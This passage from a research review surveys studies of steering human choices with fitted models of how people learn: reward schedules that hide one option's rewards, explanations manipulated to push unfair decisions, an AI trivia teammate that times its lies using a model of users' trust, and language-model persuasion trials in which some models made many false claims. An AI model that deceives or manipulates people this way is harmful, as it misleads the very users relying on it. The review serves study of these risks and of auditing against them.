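1. They fitted a recurrent neural network to the choices of 484 people who had done the task without an optimizer trained to steer them. A recurrent network has an internal state that changes after every choice and reward, and here it turned that state into a probability for each option. This was the learner model.
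2. They trained a second network, the optimizer, against the learner model. On each trial it received the learner model's internal state, the trial number and the number of rewards already placed, and selected one of the four possible placements. It earned a point whenever the learner model chose the target. The software enforced the rule of 25 rewards per option.
3. They tested the trained optimizer on 157 new people. The learner model now made no choices of its own. It tracked each person's choices and rewards, and the optimizer used the updated state to place the next reward.

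The target share was 76.4% in the learner model and 70% in people. In a trial run, Dezfouli and colleagues fitted a learner model to 1,000 simulated Q-learners without giving it the update rule. The optimizer then reached 73.8% against the learner model and 73.4% against the actual Q-learners. The method therefore loses almost nothing when the model closely matches the learner, so the 6.4-point drop in people suggests that the model of people was less accurate.

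Dezfouli and colleagues suggest that the people they tested may have differed from the people they modelled. More generally, they warn that an optimizer can push the learner model into situations that rarely occur in ordinary play, where the model's predictions may be poor. A schedule may then succeed in simulation partly because it exploits errors in the model that people do not share.

They compared the 70% with the 50% expected from evenly divided choices, and did not test a simpler schedule on the same people. Shani-Narkiss and colleagues' intuitive fixed schedule reached about 64% in the competition, so the fitted model may have added only about 6 percentage points to what a good guess could achieve. Some of that gain may come from adapting the schedule to people's choices rather than from the fitted model.

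### Swapping the models

Dezfouli and colleagues also tested each optimizer on the learner it had not trained against. All the target shares in this table come from simulations with learner models.

| Optimizer trained against | Tested on the model of Q-learners | Tested on the model of people |
|---|---|---|
| The model of Q-learners | 73.8% | 58.1% |
| The model of people | 55.2% | 76.4% |

Using the wrong model removed more than two thirds of the gain over 50%. Dan and Loewenstein's simulations with CATIE and Q-learning gave the same result. An optimizer can therefore use a lot of information about learning in general and still steer a particular learner badly. The 58.1% figure also suggests that Q-learning, at least with the settings in these simulations, poorly predicts how people behave in this task. Nobody in the experiment played against the optimizer trained on Q-learners, so its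 target share in people could be different.

### Hiding the other option's rewards

The optimizer has to place 25 rewards behind the option it steers people away from. Dezfouli and colleagues found that it places them on trials when the person is likely to choose the target, the option it steers them toward. A person who chooses the target doesn't learn that the other option held a reward. If the chance of choosing the target is 80% on each of those trials, the person finds only 5 of the 25 rewards on average. At 95%, they find about one.

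In simulations, the optimizer first rewards the target continuously. Once the learner model strongly prefers the target, the optimizer rewards it only some of the time, which saves rewards for later without weakening the preference much. Meanwhile, it uses up the other option's rewards while the learner model is unlikely to choose that option. If the learner model does try the other option, the optimizer briefly rewards the target more often to bring it back.

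In one simulation, the learner model tended to alternate between the two options. After an unrewarded visit to the other option, it usually returned to the target on the next trial. The optimizer placed a reward behind the other option on that trial, just after the learner model had left it.

The optimizer used a different plan against Q-learners. A few early rewards from the target were enough to keep the probability of choosing it at around 70% to 80%, as long as the other option gave no rewards. The optimizer therefore waited until near the end to use up the other option's rewards, while increasing the target's rewards to offset any the Q-learner received from the other option.

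Burning rewards works only because participants do not see what the other option would have paid. If they saw both outcomes after every choice, they could count 25 rewards for each option. An optimizer could still choose the order of the rewards, but it could not make one option look worse over the whole session.

### Why 70% is not a ceiling

RaCaS and the trained network are very different designs, yet both reached about 70% in people. Each result is only a lower bound on what is achievable, as with any successful attack. Shani-Narkiss and colleagues expect that their figure could be improved, because they chose many of the algorithm's details arbitrarily and never fully tuned them.

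A different optimizer can raise such a figure even if the learner stays the same. Dan and Loewenstein's adaptive optimizer reached 70% against the simulated Q-learner. Dezfouli and colleagues' optimizer later reached 73.4% against a Q-learner with the same settings, so 70% was not the learner's limit.

Proving a ceiling on how often a learner can be made to choose the target requires knowing its update rule. Suppose a learner starts on the target, repeats every rewarded choice and switches after every unrewarded one. Each of the target's 25 rewards keeps it there for one more trial. Each unrewarded choice of the target sends it away for at least one trial, unless the session ends first. The optimizer does best by ensuring that the learner never receives the other option's rewards, so that it returns to the target after one trial. In 100 trials, the learner then makes 25 rewarded choices of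 the target, 38 unrewarded choices of the target and 37 choices of the other option. No schedule, even an adaptive one, can raise this learner's target share above 63%.

The people in these experiments averaged about 70%, so they cannot all have followed that rule. No known rule describes people exactly enough to support a similar proof, so the only certain upper limit on their target share is 100%. What is achievable also depends on the budget, and an optimizer that did not have to assign any rewards to the other option could probably do much better.

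### Attention and trust

Dezfouli and colleagues also applied their method to a task in which the optimizer cannot change the rewards. In the go/no-go task, participants see 350 shapes and must press the space bar for the common "go" shape but not for the rare "no-go" shape, which appears on 10% of trials. The optimizer, which is non-adaptive, decides when the no-go shapes appear and is designed to cause as many mistakes as possible.

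Dezfouli and colleagues fitted a learner model to 770 people, then tested the optimizer on 139 others. These participants made 11.7 errors on average, compared with 9.5 when the no-go shapes appeared at random. The optimizer placed more no-go shapes late in the session, when people in the original data made more mistakes. It could not put them all at the end, because people who see many no-go shapes close together are likely to become more alert. The researchers excluded everyone who made 32 or more errors, so the result applies only to reasonably careful participants.

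Their last experiment used a trust game with ten rounds. In each round, the participant received 20 units and could invest any part of them. The experimenters tripled the investment, and the optimizer then returned 0%, 25%, 50%, 75% or 100% of the tripled amount. The experimenters had fitted the learner model to data from 232 people who received random repayments.

One optimizer learned to earn as much as possible. When 209 people played against it, it earned significantly more than random repayments did. It repaid generously at first to encourage investment, then cut repayments sharply and returned nothing in the last round. Deng and colleagues' plan against mean-based learners has the same two stages.

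Another optimizer learned to make the two players' total earnings as equal as possible, and in a test with 155 people it significantly reduced the gap. If a participant invests 10 units, the optimizer receives 30, and returning 10 leaves each player with 20. If the participant invests only 4, they keep 16 and the optimizer receives 12, so no repayment can make the earnings equal. The optimizer therefore also repaid generously in the early rounds, but did so to raise investments enough that it could split the money equally.

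### Predicting who resists

George, Iyer and colleagues (2026), in *Attractor Inversion*, reanalysed behaviour in the two-option and go/no-go tasks with much smaller networks, whose internal state has only four numbers. With networks this small, they could calculate where a person's preference would settle if the same event kept happening. For repeated unrewarded choices of one option, the preference would settle at −0.24 on a log-odds scale (a probability of 44%) in ordinary play and at +1.11 (75%) with an optimizer. They conclude that the optimizer changes how preferences develop throughout the task, beyond influencing individual choices.

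The paper also reports that where a person settles in ordinary play predicts how susceptible they are to steering. The correlation is −0.60, which accounts for a little over a third of the variation between people. The paper classes 36% of participants as resistant, and these people were close to indifferent between the options at the start.

Part of this correlation may come from how susceptibility is calculated. For each additional unit of log-odds at the start, susceptibility was 0.86 units lower. If susceptibility means the change from a person's starting point, the slope would be −1 even if people's final positions were unrelated to their starting ones. A stronger test would predict, before the session begins, the target share that each person will reach.

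George and colleagues propose using the method to audit services that control rewards. An auditor would fit a small network to each user's activity log and flag settling points that drift outside the normal range. People's preferences also change for ordinary reasons, so the audit's usefulness would depend on how often it raised false alarms.

### Choosing explanations for an AI's recommendation

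An optimizer can also use a fitted model to choose information for people to read. In *Utilizing Human Behavior Modeling to Manipulate Explanations in AI-Assisted Decision Making*, Li and Yin (2024) studied people who make yes-or-no judgments with help from an AI system that gives a recommendation and an explanation, which scores how much each feature of the case contributed. Participants judged whether a person earned more than $50,000, whether a defendant would reoffend, or whether a text was politically biased or toxic.

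Li and Yin recorded the decisions of 272 people and trained a small network to predict them from the case, the AI system's recommendation and the explanation. The network's accuracy ranged from 65% to 79%, depending on the task. They then searched for the explanation most likely to produce a chosen decision, adjusting the explanation's scores a little at a time. The recommendation stayed the same, and the new scores still had to support it overall. The search did not require access to the AI system.

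In one experiment, Li and Yin used manipulated explanations to try to make people's decisions unfair. In the income task, for example, they tried to get people to judge every man a high earner and every woman a low earner. They compared these decisions with those of people who saw explanations from two standard methods, SHAP and LIME. They measured unfairness by how much groups differed in wrong "yes" judgments and in wrong "no" judgments. The manipulated explanations significantly increased the difference in wrong "yes" judgments in the income and reoffending tasks, and the difference in wrong "no" judgments in the political bias task. In the toxicity task, the effect was only marginally significant.

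Participants rated the manipulated explanations about as transparent and useful as the standard ones. This suggests that few people noticed anything wrong, although some may have, since the ratings were only similar on average. When Li and Yin used the same method to steer people towards decisions likely to be correct, accuracy improved significantly in three of the four tasks. The exception was the toxicity task, where people were already right more than 80% of the time.

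The model predicts each decision without using earlier ones. It describes how people respond to one explanation, not how they learn from a series, so the optimizer cannot plan ahead. The results show that a model can be wrong about a quarter of the time and still be accurate enough to influence single decisions.

### Advice from a teammate that sometimes lies

An adviser who gives bad advice loses people's trust and, with it, the power to mislead them. In *Learning to Lie*, Musaffar, Gokhale and colleagues (2025) built an AI adviser that takes this into account. Twenty-five teams of three students each played 25 rounds of a trivia game with an AI teammate. In each round, the students answered individually, saw the AI's answer, and then divided influence points among themselves and the AI. The team's score was the number of points it had given to whoever answered correctly.

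For the first ten rounds, the AI answered correctly 75% of the time. In the other fifteen, it tried to lower the team's score, and it decided when to lie using a model of how the students' trust would change. When it lied, it backed the answer of the teammate with the best record so far, if that answer was wrong.

Musaffar and colleagues compared two models of trust. One, from cognitive psychology, counts the AI's past successes and failures. In its simplest form, it gives an AI with seven right answers and three wrong ones an expected trust of 8/12, or 67%, and one more wrong answer lowers this to 8/13, or 62%. Their version adjusts how much successes and failures count. The other model is a neural network that was trained on data from earlier games and uses the results of the last five rounds.

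The AI with the neural network significantly lowered the scores of its 13 teams compared with the first ten rounds. The 12 teams that faced the AI with the cognitive model also scored lower, but the drop was not statistically significant (p = 0.12). The difference between the two attacks was significant. The two AIs also had different objectives and planned different numbers of rounds ahead, so the neural network's greater accuracy as a model of the learner may not be the reason its attack was more effective. In the 2026 version of the paper, Musaffar and colleagues write that the cognitive model predicted people's ratings of their teammates nearly as well as the neural network did.

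The experiment had no group in which the AI lied at random or according to a simple rule, so it does not show how much of the damage depended on modelling trust. The teams learned to distrust the AI. Under the neural-network attack, they gave its answers fewer and fewer points, but they did not learn to rely more on their best player. Musaffar and colleagues conclude that the distrust came too late to prevent the harm. They also note that their attack needs prompt and accurate information about who was right, which a trivia game provides after every round but many real decisions do not.

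## How well models of human learning meet the theorems' assumptions

Dezfouli and colleagues steered people with an approximate model, but many of the theorems assume that the optimizer knows the learner's update rule exactly, that the rule never changes, and that the optimizer can see the learner's internal state. Some also assume rewards strong enough to put the options in any order, and most assume a learner who doesn't suspect that anyone has chosen the inputs. Psychologists have tested much of what these theorems assume, though for other purposes, by fitting models to records of people's choices.

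### The update rule

Eckstein, Summerfield and colleagues (2026), in *Hybrid neural–cognitive models reveal how memory shapes human reward learning*, recorded about 618,000 choices by 862 people. Participants chose among four options that each gave between 1 and 100 points, and the amounts drifted over time. The researchers fitted several models to most of the participants' choices and measured how many of the remaining participants' choices each model predicted correctly.

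| Model | Choices predicted |
|---|---|
| Guessing | 25% |
| Best standard reward-learning model | 60.6% |
| The same structure with any update equation | 60.8% |
| Updates that also depend on the other options' values | 65.4% |
| A separate memory of past rewards and choices | 68.3% |
| Unrestricted recurrent network | 68.3% |

The standard model is a value learner with extra terms for forgetting and for repeating or avoiding the last choice. Letting its equations take any shape barely improved the model, and the resulting value update was still nearly linear. Adding a memory that tracks past rewards over several timescales and changes how strongly the model responds to the next reward improved it more.

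This memory affects which reward schedule works best. Suppose an option pays either 90 points and then 70, or 50 and then 70. A value learner with a learning rate of 0.3 and a starting value of 50 ends at 64.4 after the falling rewards and 56 after the rising ones, so it is more likely to stay with the option after the falling rewards. But when the latest reward was the same, people stayed more often after rising rewards than after falling ones. An optimizer using the standard model would therefore choose the wrong sequence.

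LaFollette, Yuval and colleagues (2025), in *Data-driven equation discovery reveals nonlinear reinforcement learning in humans*, looked for the update rule directly. In two studies, with 455 and 177 people, participants inspected phones from a factory one at a time and after each one stated the probability that the next would work. An equation-search algorithm found the same formula in both studies:

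change in Q = a × r − b × Q²

Q is the person's estimate, and r is 1 for a working phone and 0 for a defective one. In the first study, a was 0.11 and b was 0.24, so Q stops rising at √(a/b), about 0.68, even if every phone works. In the second study, the limit was about 0.77. This rule therefore can't produce a lasting estimate of 0.8, whereas an ordinary value learner eventually passes 0.8 at any positive learning rate.

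The two rules can be hard to tell apart below the limit. Starting from zero, eight rewards bring LaFollette and colleagues' first rule to 0.60 and an ordinary value learner with a learning rate of 0.11 to 0.61. Six more rewards take the ordinary learner past 0.8, but the first rule never reaches that level. An optimizer with data from only the first eight trials could fit either rule and reach opposite conclusions about whether the target is reachable.

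In both studies, people whose estimate was above the limit lowered it after seeing a working phone, by 0.17 on average in one and 0.09 in the other. Some of this could be noise, since a person who happens to give an unusually high answer will probably give a lower one next time whatever they see. The formula explained about 20% of the variation, compared with 14% and 17% for the ordinary rule. When LaFollette and colleagues put it into the models from nine published data sets, it improved the fit in eight.

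Eckstein and colleagues' nearly straight line suggests the opposite. People reported probabilities in one task and chose among options with drifting payments in the other, so the shape of human updating may depend on the task. That would make an optimizer harder to build, because it would need the right shape for each task.

Collins (2025), in *A habit and working memory model as an alternative account*, questions whether people update values at all. Collins reanalysed seven data sets with 594 participants, who had to learn which of three keys went with each of several pictures. Someone who learns from outcomes should avoid a key that has already failed. Participants did so when they had few pictures to remember. But in four of the five data sets that included six-picture blocks, their errors in those blocks showed no sign of learning from earlier mistakes.

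The best-fitting model combines working memory with a slower habit process. Working memory learns from a single outcome but holds little and forgets quickly. The habit process strengthens the link between a picture and a key each time the person presses that key for that picture, whether or not it was correct. This process alone can't learn which key is better, but working memory leads people to press the better key often enough that its link becomes the stronger one. In a simple two-option task, the combination looks like ordinary reward learning.

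An optimizer would need a different plan for such a learner. Getting the person to choose the target many times would strengthen the habit even without rewards, while making the other option fail would affect their choices only as long as they remembered the failures. Collins cannot rule out that value learning also plays a part. A model combining memory, habit and value learning also reproduced the pattern of errors, although it fitted less well, and value learning might be easier to detect in other tasks.

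### Predicting a choice and planning a session

Binz, Akata and colleagues (2025), in *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition*, made Centaur, the most general model of human choice so far, by training the language model Llama 3.1 70B on more than 10 million choices from 160 psychology experiments. For people outside the training data, Centaur assigned a probability of about 64% to the choice they made, compared with 57% for specialized psychological models (geometric means, calculated from the published scores). It predicted choices better than the specialized models in all but one experiment.

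A model can predict choices well and still be useless for steering. Suppose someone picks option 1 for 55 trials and then option 2 for 45, because the better rewards moved from one to the other at trial 50. A model that always predicts a repeat of the last choice is right 98 times out of 99. But rewards have no effect in this model, so an optimizer that relied on it would find no rewards that change the person's choices.

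Namazova, Brondetta and colleagues (2025), in *Not Yet AlphaFold for the Mind*, found a milder form of this problem in Centaur. They had it play whole sessions in which each prediction depended on its own earlier choices instead of a person's. When the better of two options became the worse one halfway through, in some runs Centaur never switched to the other option. In another task, people explore more when they have six choices left than when they have one, but Centaur did not show this difference.

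Binz and colleagues had tested Centaur on the same kind of task and reported that its scores and exploration were similar to people's. The two results don't necessarily conflict, because different patterns of choices over time can produce the same average score. Steering depends on the pattern of choices rather than the average score.

An optimizer that plans a whole session in advance depends on simulations like these. An adaptive optimizer can replace each simulated choice with the person's real one as the session goes on, which stops some of the errors from building up. But it still has to simulate the remaining trials to plan ahead. Better simulations are possible. Eckstein and colleagues' memory model, run without human choices as input, reproduced the preference for rising rewards and people's tendency to repeat the same choice many times in a row.

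### Carrying a fitted model to a new task

An optimizer may use a model in a different task from the one it was fitted to. Binz and colleagues tested how well specialized models predict choices in new experiments, using parameters fitted to the most similar experiment in their collection. One new experiment kept the structure of the old one but replaced the spaceships in its story with magic carpets. The specialized model gave people's choices a probability of 54%, compared with 60% for Centaur. Another experiment added a third option to a two-option task. The specialized model's probability was 38%, not much better than the 33% from guessing, while Centaur's was 66%.

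The specialized models used one set of parameters for everyone, so the comparison shows that a group's parameters may not carry over to a task with one more option. It does not show whether a person who learns quickly in one task also learns quickly in another. Collins's results give some reason to doubt this, because working memory makes learning fast with two pictures and slow with six. A learning rate fitted to one of these tasks would therefore partly measure how much the person had to remember.

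Fitting a new model to each person requires a lot of data. Ji-An, Benna and Mattar (2025), in *Discovering cognitive strategies with tiny recurrent neural networks*, found that small networks needed 500 to 3,000 trials from one subject before they predicted choices better than standard models. They reduced that number by training a large network on many subjects, then using it to train a small network for each individual. For one mouse, it fell from 3,000 to 350. The same method produced networks that outperformed standard models of people in three tasks with 150 to 200 trials per person.

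### What a wrong learning rate costs

An optimizer with the right learning rule but the wrong learning rate can stop too early. The one-value learner starts at 0 and passes 0.8 after 5 rewards at a learning rate of 0.3, but after 16 at a rate of 0.1. If the optimizer uses a rate of 0.3 and stops after 5 rewards, but the true rate is 0.1, the learner's value is only 0.41. With the earlier choice rule and β = 3, the learner then picks the target 77% of the time instead of the expected 92%.

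Assuming too low a learning rate does less harm than assuming too high a one. If an optimizer assumes 0.1 when the true rate is 0.3, it still reaches the target but gives 16 rewards instead of the 5 needed, wasting 11. Sixteen rewards are enough whenever the rate is at least 0.1, even if the exact rate is unknown. But the choice engineering task provides 25 rewards, so using 16 leaves only 9 for the rest of the session.

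Errors of this size are realistic. When LaFollette and colleagues fitted their rule to each person separately, the weight on the latest reward averaged 0.21 in the first study, with a standard deviation of 0.18. An optimizer could try to correct its estimate by watching the person's choices, but this is slow. Even if the person learns nothing in the meantime, it takes about 27 choices on average to distinguish, with odds of 20 to 1, someone who chooses an option 77% of the time from someone who chooses it 92% of the time.

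An optimizer with the wrong learning rate can still choose the best plan in some cases. If it can give five rewards over ten trials, giving them in the last five produces the highest final value at any learning rate. With a rate of 0.1, the value ends at 0.41 with late rewards and 0.24 with early ones. The optimizer would therefore choose the right schedule and be wrong only about the final value. An optimizer that doesn't know the learning rate mostly needs to give extra rewards. Not knowing the form of the rule is more serious, because under LaFollette and colleagues' formula no number of rewards would keep the estimate at 0.8.

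Teaching by example has a similar problem when learners make mistakes in applying a rule. *Teaching and Learning under Deductive Errors* (Telle, Håvardstun and Hernandez-Orallo, 2026) studies learners who sometimes misjudge whether an example fits a concept, as when someone takes 27 for a prime number. A learner that permanently rules out every concept that seems to conflict with an example can rule out the correct one because of a single mistake. If it misjudges each example 10% of the time, the correct concept has a 90% chance of remaining after one example, 73% after three and 35% after ten, so more teaching makes this learner more likely to rule out the correct concept.

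A learner that counts how many examples seem to fit each concept can recover from mistakes. Suppose it must choose between the target and one rival that disagrees with the target on every example, and picks at random if they tie. With the same error rate, it chooses correctly 90% of the time after one example and 99% after three. The teaching sets in theorems that assume no errors are therefore too small for this learner, and the teacher has to add examples in proportion to how reliable it wants the result to be.

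Telle and colleagues tested the idea on a small language model, which had to identify which of five prime numbers divided a given number. When the examples were ones the model rarely misjudged, its error rate was always below 10% and often zero. A teacher that ignored these misjudgments could easily pick examples that led to error rates above 50%. Telle and colleagues expect people to make such errors too, but did not run any tests on people.

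### The learner's hidden state

An optimizer can't observe the values a person has learned, but it can often calculate them if it knows the learning rule. If it has supplied every reward, the only unknown is the starting value, whose influence fades quickly. At a learning rate of 0.3, ten updates remove 97% of that influence. Dezfouli and colleagues' optimizer used this approach, tracking each participant with the learner model's internal state.

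Inferring the learner's state is harder when the state is richer. Ji-An and colleagues found that one or two internal numbers were enough to predict most animals' choices in the simpler tasks, while the best networks for people had between 5 and 20. In Eckstein and colleagues' memory model, the same reward could lead to very different values depending on earlier rewards, and the difference took up to several dozen trials to disappear. The optimizer has all those trials on record in a laboratory session, but outside the laboratory people also learn from friends, other websites and past experience, so the record would have gaps.

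### How much rewards can change

In several theorems, the optimizer can push an option to the top or bottom of the learner's ranking with one large reward. In Eckstein and colleagues' memory model, value rises with reward along an S-shaped curve, so increasing a reward that is already high adds little value. However, their task had no rewards above 100 points, so it provides no evidence about much larger ones.

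Their models also include forgetting. When a person does not choose an option, its value drifts back towards where it started. If a bad experience lowers an option's value and the loss shrinks by 10% on each trial without that option, only about a tenth of the loss remains after 22 trials. Of Zuo's attacks on a UCB learner, the one that changes rewards least in total relies on one large subtraction to keep the learner away from an option for a very long time. In these models, the effect of that subtraction would wear off.

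Curiosity has a similar effect. Tuzsus, Brands and colleagues (2024), in *Exploration–Exploitation Mechanisms in Recurrent Neural Networks and Human Learners*, reanalysed the choices of 31 men in a four-option task with drifting payments. The men tended to favour options whose payments they were uncertain about, and to repeat choices from several trials back regardless of reward. Someone who avoids an option for a while becomes less certain of what it pays, which makes them more likely to try it again.

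If people keep returning to the other options, the optimizer must keep intervening. A softmax learner held at the 95% ceiling from the earlier example still chooses other options 5 times in every 100, and the optimizer may have to make those choices unattractive. The total amount of intervention then grows in proportion to the length of the session. The theorems in which it grows like log T require a learner that explores less and less.

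### A rule that changes

*Harnessing the flexibility of neural networks to predict dynamic theoretical parameters* (Ger, Nachmani and colleagues, 2024) trained a network on simulated value learners whose learning rate and choice sensitivity occasionally jumped to new values, then used it to estimate these parameters trial by trial in people. In two data sets, the estimates predicted choices better than a model with fixed parameters. In one, with 101 people, most of the improvement came from participants with bipolar disorder or depression, so it is weak evidence of changing parameters in healthy people. In the other, people's exploration changed with the phase and difficulty of the task.

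A learning rule can stay the same while its parameters change. If a person's response to reward depends on their past rewards in a regular way, as in Eckstein and colleagues' model, the optimizer can treat that response as part of the state and plan for it. The theorems' assumption fails when the change comes from something the optimizer cannot observe, such as tiredness or a new idea about how the task works.

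### Learners who suspect something

People do form such ideas. *Model-free or muddled models in the two stage task?* found ample evidence that participants misunderstand a common laboratory task, and showed that researchers could easily misclassify the strategy of someone who misunderstands it. RaCaS makes use of this tendency by giving people a pattern to discover. The students in Musaffar and colleagues' trivia game became suspicious too late for it to protect them.

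The effect of suspicion depends on what the person suspects. Someone who gives doubtful rewards half the usual weight behaves as if their learning rate were 0.15 instead of 0.3, so passing 0.8 takes 10 rewards instead of 5. Someone who decides the generous option is a trap may choose it less after every reward, which is the opposite of what the optimizer planned. Researchers could test this directly by giving two groups the same schedule and warning only one of them.

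### Whether people have low regret

The game theorems rely on the learner's regret rather than its exact update rule, which should make them easier to apply to people. But most models that psychologists fit to human choices have a fixed amount of randomness, and a fixed-β softmax learner's average regret never approaches zero. Wilson and Collins also include among their basic models a simple strategy that stays after a reward and switches after a miss. With two machines that pay out 80% and 20% of the time, this strategy picks the poorer one in a fifth of trials, so its average regret stays at 0.12.

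These models describe sessions of a few hundred trials, so people's behavior might still stabilize over thousands. Short sessions also make the guarantees weak for any learner. If regret grows like the square root of the number of trials, it can be about 10 after 100 trials, or 0.1 per trial. Regret is also a poor measure in tasks where payments drift, because a person who follows the changes can earn more than any single option would have paid.

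The plan that works against mean-based learners may not work on people, even if they have high regret. In Deng and colleagues' three-action game, the optimizer plays Top for 500 rounds and then gains for hundreds more because the learner's averages adjust slowly. Suppose the learner instead has a learning rate of 0.3, sees the payoff every action would have given, and always picks the action with the highest value. Two rounds of Bottom are then enough to make Mid look best, so the optimizer gains 2 in one round and loses 2 in each of the remaining 498. But this learner's short memory makes it easy to predict, so it would lose every round of a game that the optimizer wins by guessing the learner's next choice.

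In Dezfouli and colleagues' trust game, the optimizer profited by repaying generously at first and then cutting repayments, which hints that such a plan can work on people. But ten rounds are too few to measure long-run regret, and beating random repayments is much easier than beating the Stackelberg value.

In the choice engineering task, having no regret did not protect people from being steered towards the target option, because each option held 25 rewards. A person who chose the target on every trial would have earned as much as one who always chose the other option.

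Swap regret gives no more protection in this task. Suppose a participant finds t of the target's 25 rewards and o of the other option's 25. The other option's remaining 25 − o rewards fell on trials when the participant chose the target. Switching all their target choices to the other option would therefore have changed their earnings by 25 − o − t, as would the reverse swap. Anyone who earns 25 rewards, about the average for people who faced RaCaS, has no swap regret, whatever their target share.

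This is consistent with the cap on what an optimizer can earn against a learner with low swap regret. When both options pay the same, always choosing the target is a best response, so the cap, which is the Stackelberg value, allows a target share of 100%. Low regret limits steering only if the target pays less and the optimizer cannot change that. If the target pays 0.1 less per trial and a person's average regret is at most 0.02, the person can choose the target in at most 20% of trials.

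### Which theorems apply to people

| Theorems | Do they apply to people? | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Fastest routes and exact ceilings for a known rule | In weakened form | Some schedules work at any learning rate, but ceilings depend on the exact rule |
| Smallest teaching sets | In weakened form | People misjudge examples, so teachers need extra ones |
| Reward poisoning at a cost that grows like log T | No | People forget and keep exploring |
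| Thresholds for small changes to rewards | In weakened form | A large real advantage should still help, but nobody can calculate the threshold without the rule |
| Kearns and Li's limit on learning from corrupted data | Yes | The proof covers every learner |
| Poisoning thresholds for particular training methods | No | They come from the formula for a model's training loss |
| Securing the Stackelberg value | In weakened form | People's regret may not fall to zero, so the optimizer may get less |
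| The swap-regret cap | Not as a guarantee | Nothing shows that people reliably have low swap regret |
| The averaging limit on persuasion | Not as a guarantee | People may misjudge the source or update incorrectly |

Kearns and Li's limit applies to people unchanged because it does not depend on the learner's method. If two possible worlds produce identical data, neither a person nor an algorithm can use that data to tell them apart.

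Most of the results that would protect people are in the rows marked "no" or "not as a guarantee", or have become weaker. But some of the failed assumptions make people harder to steer. Forgetting makes reward poisoning more difficult, and a person who updates too little may be harder to persuade than a Bayesian.

### Whether poor models protect people

One view is that people are safer from steering because models of how they learn are poor. In simulation, optimizers trained against the wrong learner lost more than two thirds of their gain. A plan that depends on the exact order of rewards can also fail if people prefer rising payments and the model omits that preference. People also differ, so even a good model of the average person would be inaccurate for many individuals.

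The other view is that this protection is temporary. The advantage of Eckstein and colleagues' recurrent network over the standard model grew with more training data, and Ji-An and colleagues' method reduces the data needed from each individual by learning from many others. A service that records millions of people's choices would have enough data for both. In the four-option task, however, neither the memory model nor the unrestricted network exceeded 68.3%, and more sophisticated networks gave similar results. Some of the rest may be randomness that no model could predict.

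That randomness limits prediction more than it limits steering. A softmax learner whose two options have equal values chooses between them at random, so no model can correctly predict its next choice more than half the time. With β = 3, steady rewards can still raise its probability of choosing the target option towards 95%. Li and Yin's imperfect model was still good enough to influence people's decisions.

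RaCaS, which uses no fitted model, did about as well as Dezfouli and colleagues' trained network. Inaccurate models therefore protect people better against plans that need an exact target or a precise sequence of inputs than against a general push towards one of two options.

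## Trials and field studies of AI influence on beliefs

The reward-schedule experiments steered people's choices between two options when they had no prior reason to prefer either. Persuasion trials target opinions people already hold and use arguments instead of rewards. The optimizer is usually a language model told to argue for a position. Researchers measure how far it shifts opinions on a scale from 0 to 100, relative to a control group that had no persuasive conversation.

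### One conversation about politics

The largest of these studies, *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), tested 19 language models on 76,977 adults in the UK. Each participant rated a political statement, exchanged two to ten messages with a model that argued for a set position, and rated the statement again. Conversations lasted nine minutes on average. The most persuasive standard model, a March 2025 version of GPT-4o, moved opinions by 11.8 points. GPT-4.5 moved them by 10.5 and Grok 3 by 9.1.

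Talking to GPT-4o had a 41% larger effect than reading a 200-word message it had written, and for GPT-4.5 the difference was 52%. A month after a conversation with GPT-4o, between 36% and 42% of the effect remained.

Hackenburg and colleagues gave the models eight persuasion strategies. Supplying a lot of facts and evidence worked best, moving opinions by 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for a plain instruction to be as persuasive as possible. Techniques from psychology, such as reframing an issue in terms of the listener's moral values, did worse than the plain instruction. Across strategies, each additional checkable claim was associated with about 0.3 points more persuasion.

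Many of those claims were wrong. When the March 2025 version of GPT-4o was told to focus on facts, 62% of its claims were accurate, compared with 78% when it was told to use other strategies. But false claims do not seem to persuade better than true ones. A Llama model told to fabricate information was no more persuasive than the same model told to use facts.

### Selecting replies with a fitted model

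Some versions of the AI also received personal information, such as the participant's age, political party, starting opinion and reasons for holding it. This added only 0.4 points on average, and no method of personalization added more than one point.

Another method resembles the learner model Dezfouli and colleagues fitted in the two-option task. Hackenburg and colleagues used 56,283 earlier conversations to train a version of GPT-4o to predict how much a listener's belief would change, given the conversation so far. At every turn, the persuading model wrote at least 12 possible replies, and the system sent the one with the highest predicted effect. This added 2.3 points for two open Llama models. The smaller one, with 8 billion parameters, rose from about 6 points to about 9, matching an older version of the much larger GPT-4o. For commercial models the average gain was only 0.6 points,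 perhaps because their candidate replies were too similar for the choice to matter much.

Hackenburg and colleagues point out that the gain is probably a lower bound, because the system could choose only among replies written under a single strategy. It also chose one reply at a time. Planning a sequence greatly shortened the route for Lessard and colleagues' gradient-descent learner, but nobody knows how much it would add in a conversation. With the best combination of model, instructions and training they had tested, Hackenburg and colleagues estimated an effect of 15.9 points, or 26.5 among people who initially disagreed.

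### AI against expert persuaders

Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, compared newer models with people who had strong incentives to do well. The elite debaters, who included four world champions, chose the issues, spent about eight hours on paid research and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. The AI was told to use facts but had no model fitted to the listener.

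| Persuader | Change in opinion (points) |
|---|---|
| Ordinary survey participants | 4.7 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 |
| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 |
| Elite debaters after coaching with the AI | 9.7 |
| AI limited to human length and speed | about 10 |
| AI without limits | 13 to 14 |

The experiment in the sixth row tested how much restricting the optimizer's inputs reduces its effect. The unrestricted AI wrote 294 words per reply in under a second. When the researchers limited it to about 55 words per reply and a delay of 92 seconds, checkable claims per conversation fell from about 37 to 12, and the AI's effect fell by 4.2 points, or nearly a third. The amount of information therefore seems to explain most of the AI's advantage over people.

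The effects had mostly faded when Hackenburg and colleagues asked 2,782 of the participants for their opinions again in September 2026, five to ten months after the conversations. The AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' from 7.3 to 0.4, which was not detectably different from zero. A separate trial measured how much of a £1 bonus people gave to charity. The AI raised the average donation by 21 pence and professional canvassers raised it by 7, but neither had a detectable effect on a new donation about four and a half months later.

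Together with the 2025 result, these figures suggest that forgetting slows over time. If people lost 60% of the remaining change every month, almost none would be left after ten months, but about 14% remained. The comparison is rough because the two studies used different models and issues.

### Voters, harmful choices and warnings

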